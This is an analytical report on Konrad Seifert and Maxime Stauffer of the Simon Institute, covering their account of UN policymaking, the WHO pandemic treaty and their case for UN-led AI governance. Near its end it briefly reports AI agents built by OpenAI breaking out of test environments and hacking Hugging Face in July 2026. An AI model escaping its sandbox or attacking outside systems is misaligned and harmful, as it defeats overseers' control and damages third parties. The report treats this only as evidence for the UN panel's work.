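# Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer on working with the United Nations: their talks and interviews

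## The founders, their institute and the record of what they have said

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer co-founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in 2021. The institute is a think tank in Geneva that works with diplomats and United Nations (UN) officials on risks from new technology, above all artificial intelligence. Since then, the two have explained in talks, a workshop, podcasts and interviews how the UN works and why people who worry about very large risks should engage with it. Both came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, and through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

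### The founders and the institute

Stauffer and Seifert (2021) write in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* that they met in 2014 as students of international relations. A year later they founded EA Geneva, a local effective altruism group. Seifert left university in 2016 to build up the group's projects. He also co-founded EA Switzerland and, according to the European Leadership Network's short biography, *Konrad Seifert*, turned it into a professional organisation with a yearly budget of about half a million Swiss francs.

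Stauffer stayed closer to academia. His profile on the funding platform Manifund, *Co-CEO & -Founder of Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, lists studies in international relations at the University of Geneva and in computational mathematics at Johns Hopkins University, then research at Geneva's Graduate Institute. He then worked at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, a University of Geneva unit that brings researchers and policymakers together. The university still paid his salary during the Simon Institute's first year, and he could spend at most 60% of a working week on the institute.

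Neither man's biography lists a career in diplomacy or a post in the UN civil service. The nearest thing is the Swiss government's invitation to Stauffer, in that first year, to serve as a youth delegate on disaster risk reduction. Their knowledge of the UN in 2021 came from seven years of living in Geneva, three years of running a working group on policymaking at EA Geneva and, by their own count, more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers. They speak as go-betweens who have studied the system and know people in it, so their authority differs from a treaty negotiator's.

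The institute is named after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), the American political scientist and economist who formalised "bounded rationality", the idea that people decide with limited mental capacity and so cannot weigh everything. The name fits the original plan of Stauffer and Seifert, who wanted to help policymakers make better use of evidence when time is short and the worst outcomes are unlikely but enormous. They were concerned with global catastrophic risks, which threaten serious harm worldwide whether or not humanity recovers, and existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They planned to train policymakers, build a Geneva network of civil servants and researchers, and study how long-term policy gets made. At launch they said they did not expect to make policy recommendations or run campaigns in the foreseeable future.

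They also decided that the institute would carry longtermism in its name and avoid EA branding, partly to protect its reputation and partly to keep EA out of politics. From the start, it used a website to reach international policymakers and posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to reach supporters and possible funders.

The institute narrowed its work to AI in 2023, according to *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on the Geneva digital policy site Digital Watch. In 2024 its staff responded to successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that includes a section on AI and that UN member states adopted that September. In 2025 they were recommending designs for new UN bodies, although the institute had at first been reluctant to recommend anything.

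### How the UN decides

Decisions at the UN belong to its member states. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that someone at a Geneva summit in July 2026 asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over the rules for AI. She began by conceding that "the UN is always the sum of 193 member states." Each state has one vote in the General Assembly.

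The UN Secretariat, the civil service under the Secretary-General, prepares and carries out those decisions, and it can also make proposals. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report with 69 proposals, including a Summit of the Future. Governments then had to decide whether to hold the summit and what to adopt there, which took until September 2024.

Most of what states adopt at the UN is not legally binding. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's own business, such as its budget or the creation of new bodies. Under that exception, the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 in August 2025, which set up a Scientific Panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the programme for the Dialogue's closing sessions, describes the Dialogue as a platform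 for governments and other participants. The Panel, 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, as UN News (2026) reported. No government has to regulate anything as a result. In the same coverage, the journalist Maria Ressa said that no country can deal with AI alone and that the UN is the body that could, but asked whether its member states would move.

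Some international instruments are binding. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, can impose sanctions that every state must apply. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, usually by a vote in a national parliament, and each must then carry it out through its own laws. The treaty that comes up most in the founders' early work is the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 ban on germ weapons. Other instruments fall in between, such as the International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO), which bind its members unless a government opts out in time.

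The General Assembly and the Security Council sit in New York. The technical side is in Geneva, which hosts the WHO, the UN's telecommunications agency, its office for disaster risk reduction and the meetings on biological weapons. Almost every government keeps a permanent mission there, in effect an embassy to the UN. People in the field call this cluster of UN bodies, missions and NGOs "International Geneva". *International Policymaking for Longtermists*, a set of workshop slides by Stauffer, Seifert and Ammann, lists 3,236 meetings and 207,147 delegates there a year. This density was one of the founders' main reasons for staying in the city, and another was that they already lived there.

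### The record in order of date

The founders list ten talks from spring 2021 to spring 2022 in their review of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's first year, which the institute published on the EA Forum. Four were for academic audiences. Two of these were at the Geneva Transformative Governance Lab, one on an exercise in which participants act out a crisis and the other on computer models of policymaking. A talk at the Graduate Institute also covered computer models of policymaking, and one at University College London covered tactics for evidence-based policymaking.

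Five more talks were for EA groups or people who study existential risk. Four of these covered long-term governance and were given to EA Norway, a fellowship weekend of EA Germany, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The other, for the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, covered links between research and policy on catastrophic risk. The tenth talk, on decisions under uncertainty, was for Project King, which the founders do not explain.

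The list is thin evidence. It gives the topic and host of each talk, but not the date, the text or which founder spoke. Some of the hosts also had ties to the institute. Catherine Rhodes, executive director of the Cambridge centre, sat on the institute's governing board when it launched.

In 2021 or early 2022, Seifert and Stauffer prepared a two-day workshop on understanding and engaging with the UN system for researchers at Trajan House, an Oxford office building that housed several effective altruism and existential-risk organisations. They cancelled it to reduce the risk of COVID-19 and ran a two-hour online session instead.

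The 92 slides by Stauffer, Seifert and Nora Ammann are very probably the material for it. Their subtitle, "Understanding and engaging in the UN system", is nearly the same as the description in the review. They lay out two three-hour modules on consecutive days, and one discussion question is how "institutes like FHI" should position themselves. FHI is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had its offices in Trajan House. Nothing in the slides or the review confirms the match. The slides are undated, but they cannot be older than September 2021 because they include sessions on *Our Common Agenda*.

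The slides set out how policy changes at the UN and how outsiders can take part, and they answer three objections to trying. They explain the founders' thinking about the UN more fully than any other item in the record. They are good evidence of what the founders meant to teach, but they are an unfinished draft and poor evidence of what any audience heard. Several slides bear notes such as "REDO SLIDE", two discussions are still "tbd", and a placeholder stands in for the institute's own strategy. The details also need checking. One slide describes Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, as concerning "uranium mining for weaponization purposes", and another uses a figure of 170 countries, though the UN has 193. If the slides were for the Oxford workshop, which lasted two hours online, there was time for perhaps a third of them.

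**"The Next Page", 29 September 2023.** Francesco Pisano, director of the UN library in Geneva, interviewed Seifert for the library's podcast, as part of a series leading up to the Summit of the Future. In UN Library & Archives Geneva's *Rapid technological change & future-proof policy making* (2023), Seifert discusses how to redesign multilateralism (cooperation among many states through shared rules and institutions) when technology moves very fast. The recording is edited, but he speaks at some length in his own words. The questions in the published description, such as whether AI can stay a tool "instead of becoming our masters", are the library's wording and should not be attributed to Seifert. Pisano was a friendly host who works for the UN and had an interest in hearing that multilateralism can be repaired.

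Seifert spoke on the 2 August 2024 episode of *Ok, Doomer! The NEVER podcast* (Saltini and Seifert, 2024). The European Leadership Network, a think tank on security policy, made the series through its group for younger Europeans working on existential risk, to which Seifert belonged. He was one of three guests on a panel about how to govern and limit the risks of AI, including what the UN could do. The other two were Ganna Pogrebna, a behavioural data scientist, and Nicolò Miotto, who worked on conflict prevention at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The panel was one of several segments and came between an interview about AI in nuclear command systems and a segment with a historian on the 1920s. The recording is a reliable source for Seifert's words, but he shared the panel with two other guests and had little time to develop an argument.

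Xiao Zehui, a research assistant at a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed Stauffer about what global AI governance needs and what stands in its way. *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (Xiao, 2026) appeared on 25 March 2026 and is the longest published statement by either founder on AI and the UN. Stauffer was almost certainly speaking in 2025, because he says that member states adopted the Global Digital Compact "last year", and they adopted it in September 2024. His remark that the UN had "recently agreed" to establish the Scientific Panel suggests late 2025, though less firmly, because the idea of a panel was already in the Compact. His assessment therefore predates the Panel's first report and the first meeting of the Dialogue.

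Several people have also worked on the text. It omits the interviewer's questions. One sentence introduces a list of key events, but no list follows, and the next refers to "these two divergent priorities" when none have been mentioned. Stauffer names science, safety and access as the foundations of AI governance, while the abstract above the interview lists "science, security, and accessibility". Chinese uses a single word for safety and security, so at least the abstract was probably translated. The interview is reliable for his main views, but less so for his exact wording, or for emphasis on points where a Chinese university might have its own preferences.

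On 6 May 2026, the same centre published a one-paragraph summary of Stauffer's contribution to the Shanghai Forum. In *Global AI Governance Should Distinguish Frontier Safety from Local Deployment Adaptation*, Stauffer (2026) proposes that China and the United States take charge of the safety of the most advanced models while each country governs their use at home. The summary gives his position but is too short to show how he defended it.

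### From EA researchers to diplomats

In the first year, at least half of the talks were for people who already took existential risk seriously. From 2023 on, every host in the list above is a UN body, a security think tank or a university policy centre. But the founders had already organised a session and given a talk in July 2021 at the UN's High-Level Political Forum, the yearly meeting on its development goals, and that summer they also held an event alongside a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. They had always intended to speak to diplomats, but EA researchers were the audience that two people with a new organisation could reach during a pandemic.

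According to Digital Watch, the institute later ran a three-part series of AI briefings for permanent missions in Geneva, taught courses in English and French for missions in New York, gave live demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and held workshops to support the negotiations over the Panel and the Dialogue. The institute also advises individual officials in private. This is now the centre of its work and the part that leaves the least public record. The founders' most detailed public account of how the UN works is still a draft they wrote for researchers in Oxford.

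Their audiences also want to hear different things. In the first-year review, the founders wrote that they have to frame their work differently for different sides and should be open about doing so. For example, Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, an invitation from around 2025 to an evening in San Francisco, tells guests that the West needs to "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check" and that export controls help. It names neither founder. In the Fudan interview, from about the same time, Stauffer lists trade wars and sanctions among the dangers of escalation. A person can hold both views, but the Shanghai texts don't mention that the institute has spoken favourably of export controls.

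## How the founders explain policy change at the UN

In the slides for *International Policymaking for Longtermists*, Stauffer and colleagues define policy change as "change of a policy instrument in any direction". An instrument can be almost anything that states or UN bodies produce to steer behaviour. Examples include the Paris climate agreement, Security Council sanctions, the WHO's guidelines on drug-resistant infections, a technical standard for information security, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) for 2030, and even routine bodies such as the committee that reviews the WHO's guidelines. Either member states or the staff of an international organisation can drive the change.

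This broad definition is useful to an outsider, because someone who looks only for new treaties will conclude that almost nothing happens at the UN and will miss the guideline committee, where a researcher might have a chance of being heard. But the definition covers only the instrument itself, so a treaty that nobody obeys still counts as a policy change, as does a guideline that gets weaker.

### Small steps and rare jumps

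The central claim in the slides is that national policy changes in small steps most of the time, and that a few large shifts account for most of the total change. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory in 1993 from American politics, although the text of the slides does not credit them. Joly and Richter explain in *Punctuated equilibrium theory and foreign policy* that the institutions that normally keep new issues off the agenda also cause the occasional burst of change. The theory applies Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality to whole governments, which can attend to only a few problems at once. Pressure builds to act on the problems they ignore, and when one finally gets their attention, the correction is large.

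The pattern may not hold at the UN, and the slides give reasons on both sides. International organisations are less hierarchical than governments and spend more time building consensus. They do not answer to voters, they face less public pressure, and their mandates overlap, which blurs who is responsible for what. But like governments, they have authority to make policy, face constant demands for it and have limited capacity to respond.

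The reasons for this idea resemble those of Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2016), who tested it in *Stability and change in international policy-making*. They collected 18,523 decisions that five organisations adopted between 1980 and 2015, including 10,517 resolutions of the UN General Assembly. They used software to sort the decisions by topic, then calculated how much each topic's share of the total changed from year to year. Most changes were close to zero, but a few were very large, with a topic tripling its share or vanishing. If the organisations had adjusted smoothly to events, the changes would have formed a bell curve.

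The researchers measured this shape with a statistic called L-kurtosis, which is 0.123 for a bell curve and higher when there are more near-zero and extreme values. The European Union scored 0.228 and the UN 0.355, the highest of the five organisations. Comparable figures for bills and laws in Denmark, Belgium and the United States run from 0.25 to 0.29. Lundgren and colleagues propose friction as the explanation. The UN has the most members, they differ the most, and they usually decide by consensus. Friction and L-kurtosis were very strongly correlated (0.93), but a sample of five organisations is weak evidence.

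The UN's score also fell from 0.46 before 1991 to 0.22 afterwards, which the researchers attribute to closer agreement among its members once the Cold War ended. In that later period, then, policy changed no more abruptly in the General Assembly than in the EU. If rivalry between great powers makes UN policy change abruptly, the founders' claim should fit a divided UN better than the UN of the 1990s and 2000s.

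The test supports what the founders say about attention more than what they say about instruments. Counting resolutions by topic shows what the Assembly spends its time on, but it gives a resolution that repeats last year's text the same weight as one that creates a new body. The test also tracked only each organisation's five largest topics and grouped the rest into a single category. At the UN, that category included health and social affairs, with 1% of resolutions, and science and technology, with 2%. The sample did not include the WHO, and the researchers checked the software's sorting by hand for every organisation except the UN.

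Other work reaches similar conclusions. Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg (2017) kept both main findings in the journal version, which has the same title. Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2011), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex*, found long quiet periods and bursts of innovation in forty years of international energy institutions. But Joly and Richter note that most studies of the theory have dealt with domestic policy.

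*Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) offers a rival explanation of the bursts, in which institutions drift until states come to expect change at the same moment, as they did around the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. If so, a scheduled summit could prompt some of the change that a crisis would. This matters for the founders' advice because a summit's date, unlike a pandemic's, is known in advance, so outsiders can prepare for it.

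### What sets off a change

Stauffer and colleagues use four mechanisms to explain the rhythm of policy change. The first is attention, meaning what policymakers think about. It is scarce, depends on emotions and on what everyone else is focused on, and can shift quickly. Events trigger these shifts, and the media or committed individuals amplify them. Ambiguity helps attention shift, presumably because people can rally around a problem before they agree on what it is.

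Once policymakers are paying attention to an issue, their opinions about it start to matter. Coalitions form, some people change their minds, and others compromise. Brokers trusted by several camps can speed this up.

A change in one place can then set off changes elsewhere. The slides call this "transfer" when it comes from the top down, as with the SDGs, and "diffusion" when governments imitate each other. This is the least finished part of the model. The slide refers to three mechanisms of spread but lists only two, and a later summary of the international model omits spread. That is a pity, because most UN decisions are not binding and have an effect only if governments choose to copy them into their own policy.

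The last mechanism is the policy entrepreneur, a person who invests time and standing to push an idea onto the policy agenda. Good ones listen well, build trust, and define the problem in a way that draws people together. They assemble a small team with both technical and political skills, put in their own resources first, and have a framing ready when an opportunity comes. This also fairly describes the job the founders wanted to do, and the slides recommend it as a career. The account calls for some caution because successful entrepreneurs are much easier to find than equally skilled ones whose ideas failed. The slides offer no way to tell how much difference such people make.

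### Diplomats at two tables

The slides then turn to the two-level game, which, unlike the earlier ideas, is specific to diplomacy. It is a negotiation in which each diplomat must satisfy both foreign counterparts and political groups at home. Putnam set out the idea in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy but was too weak to win at home. Foreign pressure gave it enough strength to win, and the leaders could do what some of them privately favoured.

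Putnam defines a country's "win-set" as the international agreements that could win enough support at home. A deal is possible only where the win-sets of all parties overlap. Wide win-sets make agreement more likely, but a narrow one can help in bargaining, because a negotiator can truthfully say that parliament would never accept more. "Ratification" here covers more than a vote in parliament, since an army, a ministry or a trade union can also block a deal, in autocracies as well as democracies.

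The slides also adopt Putnam's distinction between voluntary and involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it could keep its promise but chooses not to, and involuntarily when it intends to keep its promise but lacks the domestic support to do so. Monitoring and penalties may deter voluntary defection, but they do little to help a president who lacks the votes in the Senate.

Stauffer and colleagues apply this model to 170 governments (their figure) instead of a handful, and to many topics and instruments at once. The logic still holds, because every country added to a consensus negotiation either shrinks the overlap or leaves it unchanged. This helps to explain why UN texts are often vague. There is less evidence that the model works at this scale. Putnam wrote that "metaphors are not theories" and left the formal analysis to others. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a book of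 case studies that reprints Putnam's article as an appendix, covers subjects such as East-West bargaining over Germany, arms cooperation among allies and a failed economic conference in 1933. In his endorsement, the political scientist Robert Keohane recommended the book for understanding "many bilateral negotiations", which involve two parties, while the General Assembly has 193 members.

The slides then add a "memetic space", meaning the competing frames that people put around an issue. They list nine, among them disarmament, global health, development, human rights and humanitarian action. To take an example that is not in the slides, diplomats working on the Biological Weapons Convention would treat an engineered virus as a banned weapon, while WHO officials would treat it as a matter of disease surveillance and delegates in a development forum would ask who can afford the vaccine. Each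 government sends different officials to each forum, and they may take inconsistent positions. An entrepreneur can therefore choose where to raise an issue, though a frame that gives access to one forum may rule out another.

### The pandemic treaty as a worked example

In their slides, the founders cite the WHO pandemic treaty as a case of policy change and explain it in one line: "Covid-19 as trigger (attention)". They don't apply the rest of their model to the treaty, so any such application is an illustration, not their own analysis. When they drafted the line, probably in late 2021 or early 2022, WHO member states had at most decided to start negotiating the treaty.

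Crises easily draw attention to a problem, but people have to use them to change policy. Mike Ryan, who used to run the WHO's emergencies programme, said at a meeting in May 2026 that the world has often improved its health defences only in response to crises such as SARS, Ebola and COVID-19, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). During COVID-19, Chile raised the idea of a pandemic treaty in April 2020, as Wientzek and Seidler (2021) record in *Global conceptualisation of and advocacy for an international "Pandemic Treaty"*. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, began promoting it that November, and the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, endorsed it in January 2021, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Toward a Pandemic Agreement*. In March 2021, Michel and Ghebreyesus joined 24 world leaders in publicly calling for a treaty in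 *COVID-19 shows why united action is needed* (2021). Their call compared the moment with the 1940s, when leaders built the multilateral system after two world wars, and it defined the problem in the way the slides describe.

A coalition formed, but China, the United States and Russia had not signed the call for a pandemic treaty at its launch (Health Policy Watch, *Global leaders unite in calling for new pandemic treaty*). Member states still set up a negotiating body in December 2021. At the time, the O'Neill Institute (2021) described the United States as open to a treaty without "empty promises" and thought China might resist the data-sharing central to the treaty. The negotiators finished a text in April 2025 after 13 formal rounds. A committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (PAHO, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025), and the full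 World Health Assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025 (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025).

The WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls legally binding, was not yet in force in early December 2026. States can't sign it until they adopt an annex they left for later. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, as IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* explains. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and medicines developed from them. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. They have held nine rounds since July 2025 without reaching agreement, although delegates reported considerable progress in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Member states have reaffirmed the new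 target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The model accounts well for how the treaty began, including its timing, the part Michel and Tedros played and the growth of a coalition. It also includes a role for brokers such as Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, who returned to help lead the talks in November 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The same crisis even produced both a jump (the new agreement) and small steps (the 2024 amendments to the existing International Health Regulations).

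The founders' model is worse at explaining why the treaty is stuck. Developing countries want binding contracts that guarantee them a share of the benefits, and virtually every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 round raised the point, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in *PABS negotiations extended* for the advocacy group Third World Network, reported that these countries want the contracts signed when someone gets access to a pathogen, so that access and benefits stay linked. The model would classify this dispute as one of opinion, as if the parties might come to agree, but they may understand each other perfectly well and still want different things. Putnam's two-level game fits better because it includes a domestic table, where industries can press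 their own governments, but the slides do not apply it to this case.

Attention also doesn't explain why the talks go on. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned about delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). But some delegations saw no reason to rush given the stakes, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Once a negotiation has a mandate and a place in the calendar, it can apparently continue after the public alarm that started it has faded. Finishing may depend on deadlines, which the model leaves out. States worked "until the last hour" in both 2024 and 2025, according to The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026).

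### What researchers can bring

If openings are rare and sudden, a lot depends on what researchers have ready when one comes. The slides divide useful knowledge into four kinds and rate the state of each in research on global catastrophic risks.

| Kind of knowledge | Example, adapted from the slides | State of research |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A risk has a 10% probability this century | Low to medium |
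| Explanatory | A particular cause accounts for the 10% | Low |
| Prescriptive | A government measure would cut it to 5% | Very low |
| Conceptual | Such risks can be seen as cascades of events | Medium |

The ratings are the founders' impressions from about five years ago. The founders give no method for them, and the slide carries the note "CHANGE". If the ratings were right, the field was weakest at telling policymakers what to do, which is the help they most need in a crisis. The founders wrote that work on these risks would have to aim at setting the agenda and not yet at designing policy, because there were "zero to few recommendations" to offer. This also explains why the institute avoided policy recommendations at its launch.

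Even good research can fail to inform policy. Scientists and policymakers have different priorities, timetables and language, and officials may misunderstand a finding or use it to justify what they already wanted. Timing is a bigger problem for catastrophic risks. A researcher on ordinary policy can wait for the next crisis to create an opportunity for change, but according to the slides, waiting for such windows is "potentially dangerous" here, presumably because the crisis might be the catastrophe itself.

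To judge what a better system would look like, the founders use the idea of "long-term institutional fit", which they credit to their own work of 2021 and to Epstein and colleagues (2015). It asks how well institutions match the problems they have to govern, along four dimensions:

- **Spatial:** they foster coordination across the whole world.
- **Temporal:** they prevent risks and react to shocks.
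- **Functional:** they cope with uncertainty, social context, links between problems, and technological change.
- **Representational:** they take account of people alive now and of future generations.

The slides do not rank these criteria, which can conflict. A negotiation that gives all 193 states a say may score well on coordination and representation but be too slow to respond to a shock.

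## Why the founders say AI risk needs the UN, and what sceptics answer

By 2022, Seifert and Stauffer had chosen not to specialise in AI. In the Simon Institute's review of their first year, they explained that they worked on the governance of risk in general because this suited the way diplomats talk and kept others from branding them "too partisan". Money also played a part, since only the largest of the three budgets they had drawn up, about 8 million Swiss francs, paid for expert teams on AI and biosecurity.

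A year later they were urging the UN to concentrate on AI. The Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, a submission to the UN's 2023 consultation on the Compact, covers the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The institute had run three workshops on "future-proofing the UN", where AI emerged as a priority. The submission calls for international action on the grounds that a handful of corporations build the most advanced systems, no single country can easily regulate them, and even the engineers cannot explain how the models reach their conclusions.

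The institute made four recommendations. The UN should train and hire AI experts, with scholarships for people from poorer countries. Governments and companies should report AI incidents in compatible formats. Standards bodies should agree on safety standards that each country could adapt to its own rules. Auditors of AI systems should coordinate through a forum like the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is known for its inspectors, but national nuclear regulators use this forum only to exchange experience. The institute assumed that companies are "eager to prove their trustworthiness" and would welcome audits, and its plan had no way to compel any that did not.

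Seifert discussed similar themes on his two podcasts. The UN Library & Archives Geneva page for the 2023 episode includes the questions of whether governments can "still rely solely on classical forms of decision making" and how they should weigh the interests of future generations. The 2024 panel in Saltini and Seifert covered the UN's part in limiting AI risks, AI's effects on arms control, and how well developers understand the ways others could misuse their systems. Neither episode page gives his answers, so the fullest argument for the UN is Stauffer's.

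### Science, safety and access

In the interview with Xiao, Stauffer says AI is neither safe nor equal. People can use it for harm or lose control of it, and its profits will probably go to a few. He concludes that AI governance needs science, safety and access as its foundations.

He uses "science" to mean a body that tracks what AI can do and how it affects societies. He compares the UN's Scientific Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. AI is changing economies and the balance of power in ways that nobody has experience of managing, so he worries that governments may act on wrong guesses about each other's intentions and slide into trade wars, sanctions "or worse". Shared evidence and more openness about what each government is doing would reduce the guesswork.

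Stauffer thinks AI safety requires a global regime to verify that developers follow safety protocols, and he says no reliable system for this exists. His proposal goes well beyond the forum for auditors that his institute suggested in 2023. He would also keep some models closed, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon, and leave others open so that more people benefit.

Access means sharing the value that AI creates and, in the longer term, investing in electricity, digital infrastructure and education in developing countries. Stauffer links this to safety because most of these countries will never build their own frontier models (the most advanced ones) and will have to rely on systems from the leading countries, so an unsafe model could spread to them. Even if countries like Egypt or Kenya develop their own systems, he expects elites to take most of the gains.

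Stauffer argues for the UN on grounds of legitimacy. Rich countries have driven most other efforts, including the UK's AI safety summits, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the work of the OECD, and he doubts that they can produce rules the whole world will see as fair. In the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of a session in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica's co-chair said that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

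Stauffer also rejects the view that rivalry between the United States and China makes such talks pointless. He says governments increasingly treat dialogue as something to begin once they agree, but "dialogue is most needed when trust is low." He defends the two countries' 2024 talks in Geneva on these grounds, although they produced little. His argument is good if the danger is misunderstanding, but weaker if each side understands the other correctly and still wants to win the AI race.

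He concedes that global governance is "nowhere near where it needs to be", that most member states have no tradition of governing advanced technology, and that talks on capacity building lack depth and serious cost estimates. He expects some progress to come from bilateral deals and small groups of states.

He says, without giving a source, that only about 2% of the UN system's output concerns science and technology. Lundgren and colleagues found the same share in their count of General Assembly resolutions from 1980 to 2015 (see the previous section). The figure is therefore credible for the Assembly, but their count leaves out specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union, which deals almost entirely with technology.

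He also claims that most definitions of official development assistance exclude digital infrastructure and AI, so the World Bank and Chinese development banks cannot fund AI projects. As worded, this looks wrong. The OECD committee that defines such aid has a reporting category for information and communication technology, and the World Bank has financed digital infrastructure for years. China does not belong to the committee, so its banks can lend without any change to the definition. There may well be too little money for AI in poor countries, but the definition of aid is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

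### The charge that the UN is too weak

The founders knew the objections early. In their workshop slides, Stauffer and colleagues list evidence that multilateralism is weak and fragile. States put national interests ahead of international ones in arms races and climate policy. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons took a very long time to negotiate and remain limited in scope. COVID-19 led the United States to pull back from the WHO. By the slides' rough figures, the UN's total budget is 50 billion, which is less than Switzerland's 80 billion and about 1% of the American federal budget.

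Their main reply is that nothing can replace multilateralism, because it offers instruments that no single government has, above all treaties such as the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. They add that global norms take several attempts to establish, and mention the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. The pact failed to prevent the Second World War, but the UN Charter later took up its central idea, which is presumably their point. They also treat the weaknesses as room for improvement.

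These examples are better evidence for treaties than for the UN. The Kellogg-Briand Pact predates the UN, and the Swiss government convened the 1949 conference that adopted the Geneva Conventions. A sceptic can accept that the world needs treaties on AI and still expect a few governments to negotiate them outside the UN. Having treaties as a tool also does not show that the leading AI states will sign one. Any weak institution has "room for improvement", so the phrase does not show that the UN will improve.

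### The charge that a few capitals decide

The slides also acknowledge the other objection, that national governments design policy in detail and carry it out, and that outsiders can see more clearly how to change policy at the national level. On AI, the objection goes, a few powerful countries matter so much that smaller states and the UN hardly count.

The founders answer that national policy is necessary but "most likely not sufficient". Nobody knows which route will work, so they want people working on several in case one closes. They also argue that safety depends on the least prepared state as well as the most powerful, because an event in a small country can grow into a global catastrophe.

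The weakest-link argument applies better to pandemics than to building frontier AI. A new virus can emerge almost anywhere, whereas American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to figures Costa Rica's co-chair gave in Geneva. The argument is stronger once a model is in use, because criminals can run an open model from any country. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, also warned at the same session that developers may move to places with weaker oversight. The case for several routes is sound, but it shows only that someone should work on the UN, not how many people or how much money that work should get.

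The founders wrote in their first-year review that no single country's actions could secure humanity against any of the key risks. Nuño, a commenter on the EA Forum, was unsure about this in 2022, and suggested that the world might be in a decent position if the United States, China "and maybe the UK" avoided doing anything too crazy, such as starting an AI arms race. Nuño also pointed out that the United States and Russia had agreed New START, the treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, outside any UN framework.

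Nuño's argument weakens the founders' case for the UN, because an agreement among three governments does not need the UN's 193 member states. It does not contradict the founders' sentence, since restraint by two or three countries is still international cooperation. The founders did not answer the challenge in the comments on the Simon Institute's review. They thanked Nuño, said that a full response was not the best use of their time, and pointed to a blog written for a UN audience. Stauffer's 2026 proposal at the Shanghai Forum, which leaves frontier safety to China and the United States, partly matches Nuño's view.

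The founders and the sceptics both want the leading states to show restraint, and both accept that national governments will have to enforce the rules. They disagree about whether the other 190 or so countries are needed to make AI safe, and about whether non-binding talks can change what the US and China do. The UN's new bodies now provide some evidence on both questions.

### What the UN's AI bodies have done

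The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* records. Within a month, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The United States was apparently willing to accept new bodies that had no power over it.

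Science has advanced furthest of Stauffer's three foundations. In its preliminary report in July 2026, the Panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's other findings. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Governments face a dilemma, because by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it.

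The Panel has also worked fast. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September the Panel had published a detailed account of the incident, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Panel provides the shared basis for decisions that Stauffer wanted, but others still have to decide on policy because its co-chairs chose not to recommend any, for fear of politicising the evidence.

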